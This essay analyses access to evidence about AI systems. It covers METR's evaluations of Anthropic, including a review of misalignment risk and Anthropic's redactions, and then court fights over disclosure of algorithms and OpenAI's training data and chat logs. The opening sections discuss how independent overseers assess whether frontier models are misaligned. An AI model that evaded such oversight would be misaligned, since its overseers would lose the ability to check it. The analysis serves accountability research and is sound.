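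These answers are reasonable for the omissions METR made deliberately. They are less helpful if the wish to stay on good terms influenced METR's judgment without its staff noticing, and readers can't check whether an omitted claim was really irrelevant. A commenter on METR's summary wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Unlike Galanter's one-shotters, METR has to consider reprisals, since it needs the company's cooperation for the next review.

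### Three sets of terms in one autumn

METR published several more assessments of Anthropic between September and November 2026, and three of them show how much the terms could differ. In September, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Jurkovic and colleagues' review followed in October. The third, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Some of the table's details about that assessment come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

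| Assessment | What METR saw | Time or effort | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview; a few tests of its own | 10 business days of access to the model, with visible reasoning | Could review and edit METR's summary |
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report, and nothing else | "Relatively lightweight" | Could veto or redact; did neither |
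| Research acceleration, 5 November | Internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use; about 15 staff interviews | 11 weeks, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this |

The September assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic. METR's ten days of access, though longer than most of the documented testing windows, only supplemented that information. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card.

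Jurkovic and colleagues had even less material, and Anthropic had more power over what they wrote, but they still published serious criticism. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After feedback from Anthropic, they made minor changes that did not affect their conclusions.

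An unused veto is weaker evidence of a company's tolerance than it seems, because readers may never learn about a review that a company blocks. Even so, Anthropic removed nothing from the review it could have vetoed, then removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment, which it could only redact. The most likely explanation is that Jurkovic and colleagues were commenting on an argument, which they could do without revealing many secrets. An evaluator who spends eleven weeks with internal data learns things that competitors would like to know, so deeper access probably leads to more redactions.

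### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. He wanted them to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. Six METR employees would work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

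METR had already worked inside companies on a smaller scale. Its *Updates* list a three-week exercise at Anthropic, published in March 2026, and another at OpenAI, published in October, in which a METR employee worked with someone from Redwood Research. Each exercise tested one part of a company's defences. The new arrangement is broader and has no announced end date.

Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand a frontier company's systems as well as the company itself does. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would examine that information on the public's behalf and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions".

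The terms of publication also changed. Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬, but EconoTimes notes that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. METR had published its approach to risk assessment the day before the announcement, on 14 October. Under that approach, as METR applied it in November, METR may disclose any use of a company's right to redact. In the May pilot, it could disclose only the redactions it considered highly relevant.

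Gyges (2026) had already rejected the plan in September, a month before these terms appeared, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small, was not independent, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also housed some of those employees. Gyges thought that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from such work.

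METR has partly solved the problem of funding. It relies on donations, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, which presumably lets it hire more people. Its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

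The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have government authority, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them. Anthropic's own criteria state that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess, yet the METR team needs access to Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools to do this work. If Anthropic withdrew that access, more donations would not help METR.

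### Seeing the evidence and being able to show it

The November assessment had the deepest access of the three in the table. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before the October announcement. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this figure highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

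METR could publish some of the analysis behind this. Scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers can question these figures and the choices behind them. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

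To mark the gaps, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. So readers know a good deal about what is missing, but they can't evaluate it. This matters more because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure which was right.

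A simple calculation shows how much then depends on the evaluator. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's models pose a high risk, and an evaluator with full access reports that the risk is low. Suppose also that the evaluator correctly reports low risk in 90% of the cases where it is low. If it wrongly does so in 10% of the cases where the risk is high, the reader should now put the chance of high risk at

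(0.2 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 2.7%.

If poor judgment or a wish to keep the company's goodwill raised that error rate to 40%, the answer would be 10%. Without the evidence, a reader can't form an independent view and has to guess the evaluator's error rate, because METR's reviews of frontier companies are too few and too recent to estimate it from.

Deep access still let METR publish a valuable criticism of Anthropic's public risk report in August, one that no one could have made from the public version alone. That version described the effect of AI on the speed of Anthropic's research as significant but still short of a doubling. METR had also read the private version, where, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it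 plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

In a companion review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Publishing this is some evidence against the worry that METR's verdicts depend on goodwill. It is only a mild test, though, because Amodei himself had warned in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors.

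Six weeks before the November assessment, Cotra (2026), a METR employee writing in her own name, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an evaluator's verdict is not enough. She accepted that outside scientists generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she didn't want them to also have to trust evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent, and a company gains less by choosing a friendly one. Other companies can also learn from the details, which they mostly get from public documents because it is difficult for competitors to share them privately.

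Cotra conceded that confidentiality would always prevent full transparency. METR's August 2026 investigation covered an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR described its methods but did not release its prompts or code, but Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret the report about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment can't interpret the evidence that Anthropic removed.

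A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the omitted information, which she described as highly commercially sensitive. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. The committee would have a check on METR's judgment if a second evaluator examined the same evidence in confidence, but that evaluator would also need Anthropic's permission.

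## Court cases over access to algorithms

A court can order a company to hand over evidence, whereas an evaluator who works by agreement sees only what the company is willing to show. Cen and colleagues examined how requests for such orders fared in 13 cases and groups of cases. Their main finding is that claimants in discovery often have to justify access with facts that only access would reveal. For example, a rejected job applicant who asks how a screening tool scored other people may be told that she hasn't shown that the tool treats her group differently, even though she needs those scores to show it.

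### How the researchers chose and read the cases

Cen and colleagues started with important cases they already knew, a casebook on law and algorithms, and news reports. They then followed citations to and from those cases. They also used AI-assisted search tools, because judges often settle access disputes in interim orders that are hard to find in the case files. Few AI lawsuits have reached a final judgment, so the researchers included older disputes about automated tools. They coded each case for ten features, such as whether the side holding the evidence claimed trade secrets.

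The arguments against disclosure fell into two groups. Some were that the claimant didn't need it, for instance because published descriptions of the system were enough or because the system hadn't made the decision. Others were that disclosure would be harmful or expensive, however much the claimant needed it. A claimant without inside information can't answer the first kind of argument, and so can't show a need that outweighs the second. Cen and colleagues call this the *privatization of proof*. Control over proof passes to a private party that can demand a justification for access while withholding the information needed to provide one.

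Courts have good reason to require some justification before granting access to an algorithm, since a company could otherwise bring a weak claim just to read a competitor's code. The requirement is unfair to the challenger only when the other side holds all the facts needed to meet it.

We can't determine from the collection how often good claims fail this way. When a company hands over its records without contesting the request, there is no ruling to collect, so the collection probably makes disclosure look rarer than it is. But it also leaves out people who never sued because they couldn't prove their case, and a settlement can end the search for evidence before anyone learns what the evidence would have shown.

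Suppose 100 claimants ask companies for source code. Sixty companies agree, and courts refuse 35 of the other 40 requests. A study of contested requests would find a refusal rate of 88%, although only 35% of all 100 claimants went without the code. If another 200 people with equally good claims never sued, 235 out of 300 people, or 78%, would have gone without it.

### TrueAllele and FST

DNA from a crime scene is often a mixture from several people. TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, uses repeated random simulation to interpret such mixtures. It reports a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence would be if a particular person had contributed to the sample than if they had not. The result depends on choices such as how many contributors to assume and how to treat faint signals. Researchers can test the program on many samples of known origin, but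 nobody can check the ratio in an individual criminal case against the truth.

Defendants have repeatedly asked for TrueAllele's source code so that they could challenge its results. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, a California trial court granted the request, but the appeal court reversed that decision in 2015 because the defence had not shown a specific enough need. The appeal court thought the argument for seeing the code was weaker because the declaration supporting the request showed a good understanding of TrueAllele's method, and because patents and articles also described that method. Yet a declaration that showed less understanding would hardly have made a better case for access.

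Two programs can follow the same published method but use different thresholds or process the data differently. A fault may lie in those details, which a description of the method doesn't determine.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered disclosure. It found that Cybergenetics or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that Mark Perlin, TrueAllele's developer, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed publications. All the studies the prosecution cited also predated the version of the program used in the case.

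The defence in *Pickett* could also cite FST, a similar program. A federal court had ordered disclosure of FST's code in 2016, and an independent audit found that the program left out some *loci* (locations in the genome) that carried little information. The documentation did not mention this, no validation study had caught it, and it made defendants look more likely to be guilty.

Leaving out weak evidence can matter, as a simplified example shows. If the loci are independent, the program multiplies their likelihood ratios. Suppose the informative loci give a combined ratio of 3,000, and three weak loci each give 0.7, which slightly favours the defendant. Including all the loci gives 3,000 × 0.7³, or about 1,030. Leaving out the three weak ones gives 3,000, nearly three times as high.

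The *Pickett* defence had a concrete example from FST, a different program, of an error that only the code would reveal. The *Chubbs* defence could not have used it, because the *Chubbs* ruling came more than a year before the FST order. The first challenger to win disclosure had to do so without such an example. Because a first disclosure can help later challengers, a developer has reason to resist it harder than a single case would justify, much like Galanter's insurer, which pays extra to avoid a bad precedent.

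Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to TrueAllele's source code. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21. The table groups them by the legal test for admitting scientific evidence. Under *Frye*, judges consider whether scientists in the field generally accept a method, while under *Daubert* they consider its reliability more directly, including whether anyone can test it.

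| Test | Disclosure refused | Disclosure ordered |
|---|---|---|
| *Frye*, state courts | 12 | 1 |
| *Harper* (Georgia, similar to *Frye*) | 4 | 0 |
| *Spencer* (Virginia, a mixture) | 2 | 1 |
| *Daubert*, state courts | 3 | 0 |
| *Daubert*, federal court | 0 | 1 |

Cen and colleagues conclude that the choice of test makes little difference, though four *Daubert* cases are too few to be sure. The three successful requests were among the more recent, and in each the defence cited errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software.

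The *Pickett* court compared the earlier rulings admitting TrueAllele's results to a "house of cards", because each had relied uncritically on the same evidence from the developer. The 21 refusals are therefore not independent judgments that the code was unnecessary.

Cybergenetics still had a serious argument against disclosing the code. It sells the program, so a leak could help its competitors. It had also offered defendants manuals, articles and supervised demonstrations. A good validation study shows whether a program gives correct answers, and reading the code may not show this. But few of the program's validation studies were independent, and none covered the version in question.

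Access to the code could also be too restricted to be useful. In *Pickett*, Cybergenetics offered an inspection at the prosecutor's office under video surveillance, allowing only handwritten notes and no electronic devices. The reviewer would have needed $3 million in insurance and faced an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The court found that these terms would prevent a meaningful review and ordered disclosure under a *protective order*, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it.

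### Scores that people could not check

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that it was enough for a defendant to see his own inputs and risk scores, without the method that connected them. Eric Loomis had been sentenced to six years in prison after COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, rated him a high risk for reoffending on all three of its scales. The sentencing court also considered other factors. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the assessment without knowing how COMPAS weighted its inputs or whom it compared him with.

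The Supreme Court disagreed, noting that Loomis could check the 21 inputs from his criminal history, see his scores and read the company's public guide, and that studies in other states had found the tool reasonably accurate. Checking the inputs would let him correct a mistaken arrest record, but not show that the tool gave arrests too much weight. Even if a score were just a weighted sum of the 21 inputs, his own result would give him a single equation with 21 unknown weights.

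The court acknowledged that nobody had yet completed a validation study on people in Wisconsin, and it relied partly on one from New York. As a remedy, it required reports containing COMPAS scores to include a written warning to the sentencing judge that the company keeps its method secret and that a local validation study is missing. The warning makes the judge more cautious, but it doesn't help the defendant show that a particular score is wrong.

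The federal court in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) was less willing to accept unverifiable scores. The district used EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS Institute, to rate teachers by their students' progress on tests, and relied on the ratings when deciding whom to dismiss. SAS refused to show the source code even to the district, which admitted it had never checked the scores independently.

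During the lawsuit, the teachers' expert saw part of the code under a protective order but still couldn't reproduce the scores. EVAAS calculates all the scores together, so checking one teacher's score requires data on the others, and correcting one could change everyone else's. The expert's failure weakens the developers' claim that a general description is enough, but it also means that source code alone may not help a challenger much.

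The court did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. It reasoned that if a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms that nobody can check, the remedy is to stop the agency from using them that way. It let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go forward but rejected their other constitutional claims. In a later settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

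Wisconsin's solution left the disadvantage of secrecy with the defendant, while the Houston settlement moved it to the agency that chose the tool. The settlement fits the economic argument for putting the burden of proof on the better-informed party, except that the school district knew little more about the code than its teachers did. Unlike them, the district could refuse to buy a program it couldn't explain. The Houston case also rested on the constitutional duty of public bodies to follow fair procedures, which generally doesn't bind private employers or insurers.

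Claimants sometimes get everything they need to check an algorithm. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled people in Idaho challenged a formula that had cut their care budgets. The state had to produce the training data, the weights, and each participant's inputs and results. It had never tested the tool's accuracy, and in 2016 the court ordered it to redesign the tool and test it regularly. The tool was fairly simple and a state agency had built it, so the claimants did not have to get the method from a software company.

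### How much disclosure costs

Producers also object to the cost of finding and reviewing records. This objection is legitimate because requests for records must be proportionate, but the cost estimate usually comes from the producer, which doesn't want to do the search.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system accused people of unemployment benefit fraud with no human involvement. When the state auditor later reviewed more than 22,000 of these decisions, 93% turned out not to involve fraud.

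In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, the unemployment agency proposed to produce claimants' records by opening each screen, printing it and scanning the page. The contractors that had built the system also wanted the records, and their lawyers argued that a single database query could export the same data. The judge couldn't tell who was right without hearing from technical staff, but made clear that the agency could not use its control of the data to make the most laborious method the standard. The court also rejected cost estimates of more than $1 million from one state department and $1.5 million from the agency as reasons to withhold evidence.

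The records alone did not prove the claimants' case. The court barred their algorithms expert from testifying because they had named him only to rebut the defendants' experts and had not filed the full report required for broader testimony. The defendants had mostly called their witnesses to describe facts, so he had little expert opinion to rebut.

### When a human makes the final decision

A company or agency can also argue that its tool's workings are irrelevant because the tool only advised the person who made the decision. But the records it withholds may be the best evidence of how much that person relied on the tool.

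*Mehrara v. Canada* (2024) concerned Chinook, an Excel-based tool that Canadian immigration officers used to view information from many visa applications at once and choose from ready-made reasons for refusal. Two applicants argued that this way of presenting their information had limited the officer's judgment. The government replied that Chinook only displays information and doesn't assess it. The Federal Court accepted this and did not require the government to produce the spreadsheets, the officer's working notes or the scores from a separate risk tool.

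Some of the government's reasons were sound. The information in the spreadsheets was also in the main case file, and no risk score existed for the applicants. But the applicants were complaining about what the officer saw on the screen, which the department deleted every day. The court said that daily deletion might not be best practice but did not order a change.

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, used an algorithm called nH Predict to refuse older patients further care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth says that the tool is only a guide and that physicians decide. This defence helped the lawsuit continue, because UnitedHealth had also promised in its insurance documents that physicians and clinical staff would make these decisions. If the algorithm made them instead, UnitedHealth broke its contracts, so the algorithm's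 role is the central question in the case.

UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of discovery to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. The court refused. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gave the plaintiffs much of what they wanted:

- documents on how nH Predict works, what UnitedHealth hoped to gain from it, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions;
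- the names of the people who developed it, and records of its review by the company's internal AI board;
- performance and disciplinary records of the staff who recommended care, going back to November 2017;
- material from government investigations into the company's use of AI in these decisions.

UnitedHealth objected that one of the requests wrongly assumed that nH Predict made coverage decisions, but the court left that question for later in the case. The Canadian court had let the government's description of its tool determine what evidence the applicants could see, whereas the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose evidence that could test such a description.

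The plaintiffs were also helped by a US Senate investigation, which had reported that UnitedHealth's rate of refusals for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict. The court cited the report when it rejected UnitedHealth's attempt to withhold all documents from before July 2019. But the court refused the plaintiffs' request for documents on two other types of facility, because UnitedHealth submitted a sworn statement that it did not use nH Predict for them and the plaintiffs had no evidence to contradict it.

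The court also refused them the tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines, which it considered irrelevant to a claim about broken contracts. This is a reasonable limit if the only question is who made the decisions. It does mean that the case may reveal little about whether nH Predict's predictions were accurate. (The test for access disputes that Cen and colleagues propose also starts from what the legal claim requires.)

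The plaintiffs in the lawsuit allege that more than 90% of refusals were reversed when patients appealed, as Zachary (2026), in *[ICYMI] Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*, explains. Reports about the lawsuit often describe this as a 90% error rate, and Cen and colleagues repeat that figure. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both allegations are right, 10,000 refusals lead to about 20 appeals, of which 18 succeed. The other 9,980 refusals could be mostly right or mostly wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among refusals that weren't appealed may well be lower than 90%.

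The case has moved slowly since then. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for discovery and for deciding whether the lawsuit can proceed as a class action. UnitedHealth later asked to add a defence based on regulated insurance rates. In August, the plaintiffs objected that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

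### Evidence divided between a vendor and its customers

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose hiring software many employers use, and was rejected every time. He sued the company in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He had no inside information, but one rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 the court found that the speed and pattern of the rejections made automated screening plausible enough for the case to go ahead. Simple evidence, such as the time on an email, can sometimes help a claimant get past this first stage.

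Proving discrimination requires much more. The plaintiffs need to compare rejection rates across groups of applicants, so they need to know who applied and who was rejected. They have looked for this evidence in two places.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), Mobley asked for the data on applicants' group membership that Workday had used to check the relevant models for bias. Workday said that no such data existed and argued that its Candidate Skills Match tool was "an algorithm, not a model". Mobley's lawyers pointed out that a Workday fact sheet described statistical tests of that tool for bias, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the company's statement.

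The parties also disputed other bias-testing data, which Workday's lawyers had selected. On 29 May 2026, the court ruled that *attorney-client privilege*, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential, protected this data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that the court relied on Workday's statements that the tests were for legal advice, not business purposes, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator. Mentioning the tests in the fact sheet did not remove the protection.

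One argument for this rule is that companies might test less if every bad result could be used against them. But it lets a company tell customers that it tests for bias while withholding the data from people who say that bias harmed them. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies have lawyers direct bias testing to preserve the privilege. If many companies follow that advice, future claimants will find less evidence from these tests.

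The other place to look is the employers' application records. Workday stores them, but under its standard contract each customer owns its own data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The court decided that Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand and so could not be made to produce it. The plaintiffs demanded records from some of the employers, who told them to ask Workday. The court encouraged the parties to work together on a solution. Even with the records, comparison would be difficult because employers can configure the tools differently.

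The court did order Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its workforce and documents related to federal anti-discrimination checks. Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff, so these records may show whether it knew of possible disparities. But they cover only one employer, and Mobley applied to more than 100.

MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026) reports that on 22 June, Judge Rita Lin allowed discrimination claims against Workday under California law, even for applicants in other states, because the company had allegedly designed and run the tools from California. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused on 6 July to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can sue under federal law over practices that disadvantage older people. The plaintiffs can now bring claims for more people, but they still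 need the employers' records to show how the tools treated those applicants.

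## The publishers' search for evidence inside OpenAI

Mobley and most of the other claimants in these access disputes had far less money than the companies and agencies they challenged. The New York Times, by contrast, has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, according to *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). Its dispute with OpenAI therefore helps separate the effects of having little money from the effects of not holding the evidence.

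The Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles. In April 2025, about a dozen similar suits were combined before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles the disputes over evidence. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers now assert rights in 10.8 million works.

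The publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), say the central questions are how much of their work OpenAI used to train its models and how often the models reproduce it for users. They also object to ChatGPT fetching their web pages to answer questions. OpenAI's main defence is *fair use*, which permits some copying without a licence and depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the originals. How often the models copy the publishers' work therefore matters to both sides.

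The publishers could test ChatGPT from outside, and the Times attached examples of copied passages to its complaint. OpenAI replies in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times manipulated its prompts to force those results, and that people don't use ChatGPT that way. Queries can show that a model can reproduce an article, but only the chat logs show how often it does so for ordinary users. Queries also don't reliably reveal the training data, since a model may never repeat an article it learned from.

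### A room in San Francisco

In February 2024, the Times asked for documents about its articles in the training data. Book authors in a related suit tried a more direct method, the *request for admission*, which asks an opponent to confirm or deny a specific fact, in this case whether each of their works was in the data. This method would be unwieldy for the publishers, who would need 54 million requests to ask about 10.8 million works in just five datasets.

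At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI's lawyer said the company had no tools to search the training data efficiently and a search would take either side a very long time. The court therefore ordered a "sandbox", a tightly controlled setup in a room in San Francisco where the publishers could search the data themselves on OpenAI's equipment. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches before they finished.

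By 20 November, the publishers' lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, according to The Verge's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). That day they told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased all their programs and search results from one of the virtual machines (software-based computers) set aside for them. OpenAI says the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using for storage. It also says that no data was lost and that the Times only had to rerun its searches.

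The two sides disagree about who was at fault and how much the loss mattered. But even by OpenAI's account, the publishers had to repeat work because they kept it on OpenAI's machine. More money would have paid for the repeated searches, but it would not have given the publishers control of the machine.

The parties then spent three months negotiating which searches OpenAI would run. The publishers say they received the results of OpenAI's searches of the training data nine months after the September hearing.

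Two obvious ways to find an article in training data are to search for its web address and to search for short runs of its words, such as any six in a row. An address search misses copies republished on other sites. A six-word search misses a copy in which every sixth word is different, and it also produces false matches, because phrases like "people familiar with the matter said" appear in countless unrelated articles. Sterne Kessler, a law firm, says that inspection rules designed for source code fit training data badly because the data is so large and comes in many formats. Defendants can also use the data's size to argue that a request is disproportionate.

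The authors in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a California case, obtained a whole dataset instead. OpenAI had offered only documents of at least 20,000 words from "English Colang", a dataset used to train GPT-4. This would have excluded short works and any books stored in pieces. In January 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to give the authors' lawyers the complete dataset, as Debevoise & Plimpton's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) explains. The court let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical details secret and required a new security protocol, which is also secret. The lawyers could then search their own copy without depending on OpenAI's machines, provided they could afford the computing power and the experts. A second copy does give thieves another target, as OpenAI had objected.

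### Which conversations to keep

An earlier problem was that OpenAI routinely deleted some chat logs and compressed others for long-term storage, which made them hard to search. In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve its logs. OpenAI replied that it could not pick out only the conversations that referred to the publishers' work. If that was true, the court had to either make OpenAI keep every log or let potential evidence be deleted.

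On 13 May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting chat logs and to store separately the ones it would normally have erased, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI's privacy objection is strongest here, since the order required it to indefinitely keep the private chats of a vast number of people unconnected to the lawsuit because a few might contain news articles. Later proceedings ended this broad requirement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What "AI Discovery" Means* (2025).

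The publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs while the order was in force. They also say that since the Times sued, OpenAI has compressed tens of billions of ChatGPT logs and destroyed almost all logs from other companies' software that uses its models. In February 2026, Wang spoke of "an ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied with her order.

### The fight over 20 million chats

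OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI removed identifying details from the sample but then refused to hand over the full sample.

In its appeal, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the publishers' claims about ChatGPT's answers. A letter from the company, quoted by Willison (2025), compared the case to Gmail, saying that courts don't let people who sue Google search the emails of tens of millions of users. In their own letter, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext".

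Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, as Berg (2026) reported in *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*. Stein reasoned that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business, and that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

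A less intrusive method may have been possible. OpenAI could have searched the sample for relevant chats and given the publishers those it found, plus a random selection of the rejected chats so they could check what the search had missed. If 0.01% of the sample was relevant, it contained about 2,000 relevant chats. If the search missed half of them, the nearly 20 million rejected chats would include 1,000 relevant ones, or about one in 20,000. By the 3/*p* rule, the publishers would have needed to check about 60,000 rejected chats for a 95% chance of finding at least one relevant chat. That would have taken a lot of reading, but it would have exposed far fewer people's conversations than handing over all 20 million.

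The order's safeguards reduced the harm. OpenAI removed or masked personal information and provided the data under access controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats. The sample still can't be completely anonymous, because people describe events in their lives that others might recognise even without a name. Even so, the privacy objection was weaker against this sample than against the order to keep everyone's deleted chats.

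OpenAI produced the first version of the sample on 15 December, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the fact-gathering period ended. The publishers say that many of their names and web addresses, which are obvious search terms, were still missing.

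In September 2025, the court refused OpenAI's own request for prompts and answers from the Times's internal AI tool. It found them irrelevant to the main copyright issues and said that reviewing tens of thousands of entries would be disproportionate in any case. The request differed from the order for 20 million chats because what Times staff asked an AI tool has much less bearing on whether ChatGPT copies articles.

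### Project Giraffe

The publishers' most serious allegation is that OpenAI misled the court about what it could search. It concerns Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study and limit the reproduction of copyrighted text. Vincent Monaco, the engineer OpenAI chose to testify about the subject, had given the court five sworn declarations. According to a news report reposted by Currier, Wang found him badly prepared when the publishers' lawyers first questioned him in January 2026, and ordered him to answer questions for another three and a half hours. He did so on 8 April.

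In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, relying largely on that testimony. Their motion contrasts several of OpenAI's earlier statements with what the publishers say they have since learned.

| Date | What OpenAI or its witness told the court | What the publishers allege |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI had no tools to search the training data efficiently | OpenAI had already searched it for the publishers' work |
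| May 2025 | OpenAI had no mechanism to search a large set of logs for specific content | Project Giraffe had tools that did this |
| August 2025 | Twenty million chats was far more than Monaco had ever de-identified with the tool he planned to use | OpenAI already had 78 million de-identified chats |

These statements don't all contradict each other. A company may be able to search a prepared collection of 78 million chats but not tens of billions of compressed ones, and Monaco's statement about de-identification was about one tool. OpenAI's lawyers had also argued that Giraffe's analysis answered a different question from the publishers', though a closely related one. The public can't settle the matter, because the published motion blacks out most of Monaco's important answers.

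Even so, the court would have benefited from knowing that OpenAI could search some large collections. The publishers had proposed that OpenAI search each month's logs for their work before deleting or compressing them, and OpenAI had objected that it lacked the technical ability. With that information, Wang might have found a compromise between keeping everyone's chats and losing the evidence.

In March 2026, before Monaco's second examination, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block copied text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In May, OpenAI told the publishers that the collection of 78 million chats had been available on one of the inspection machines since April 2025. If so, the publishers had been able to open it for a year without knowing what it was. OpenAI had opposed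 producing the collection during that time.

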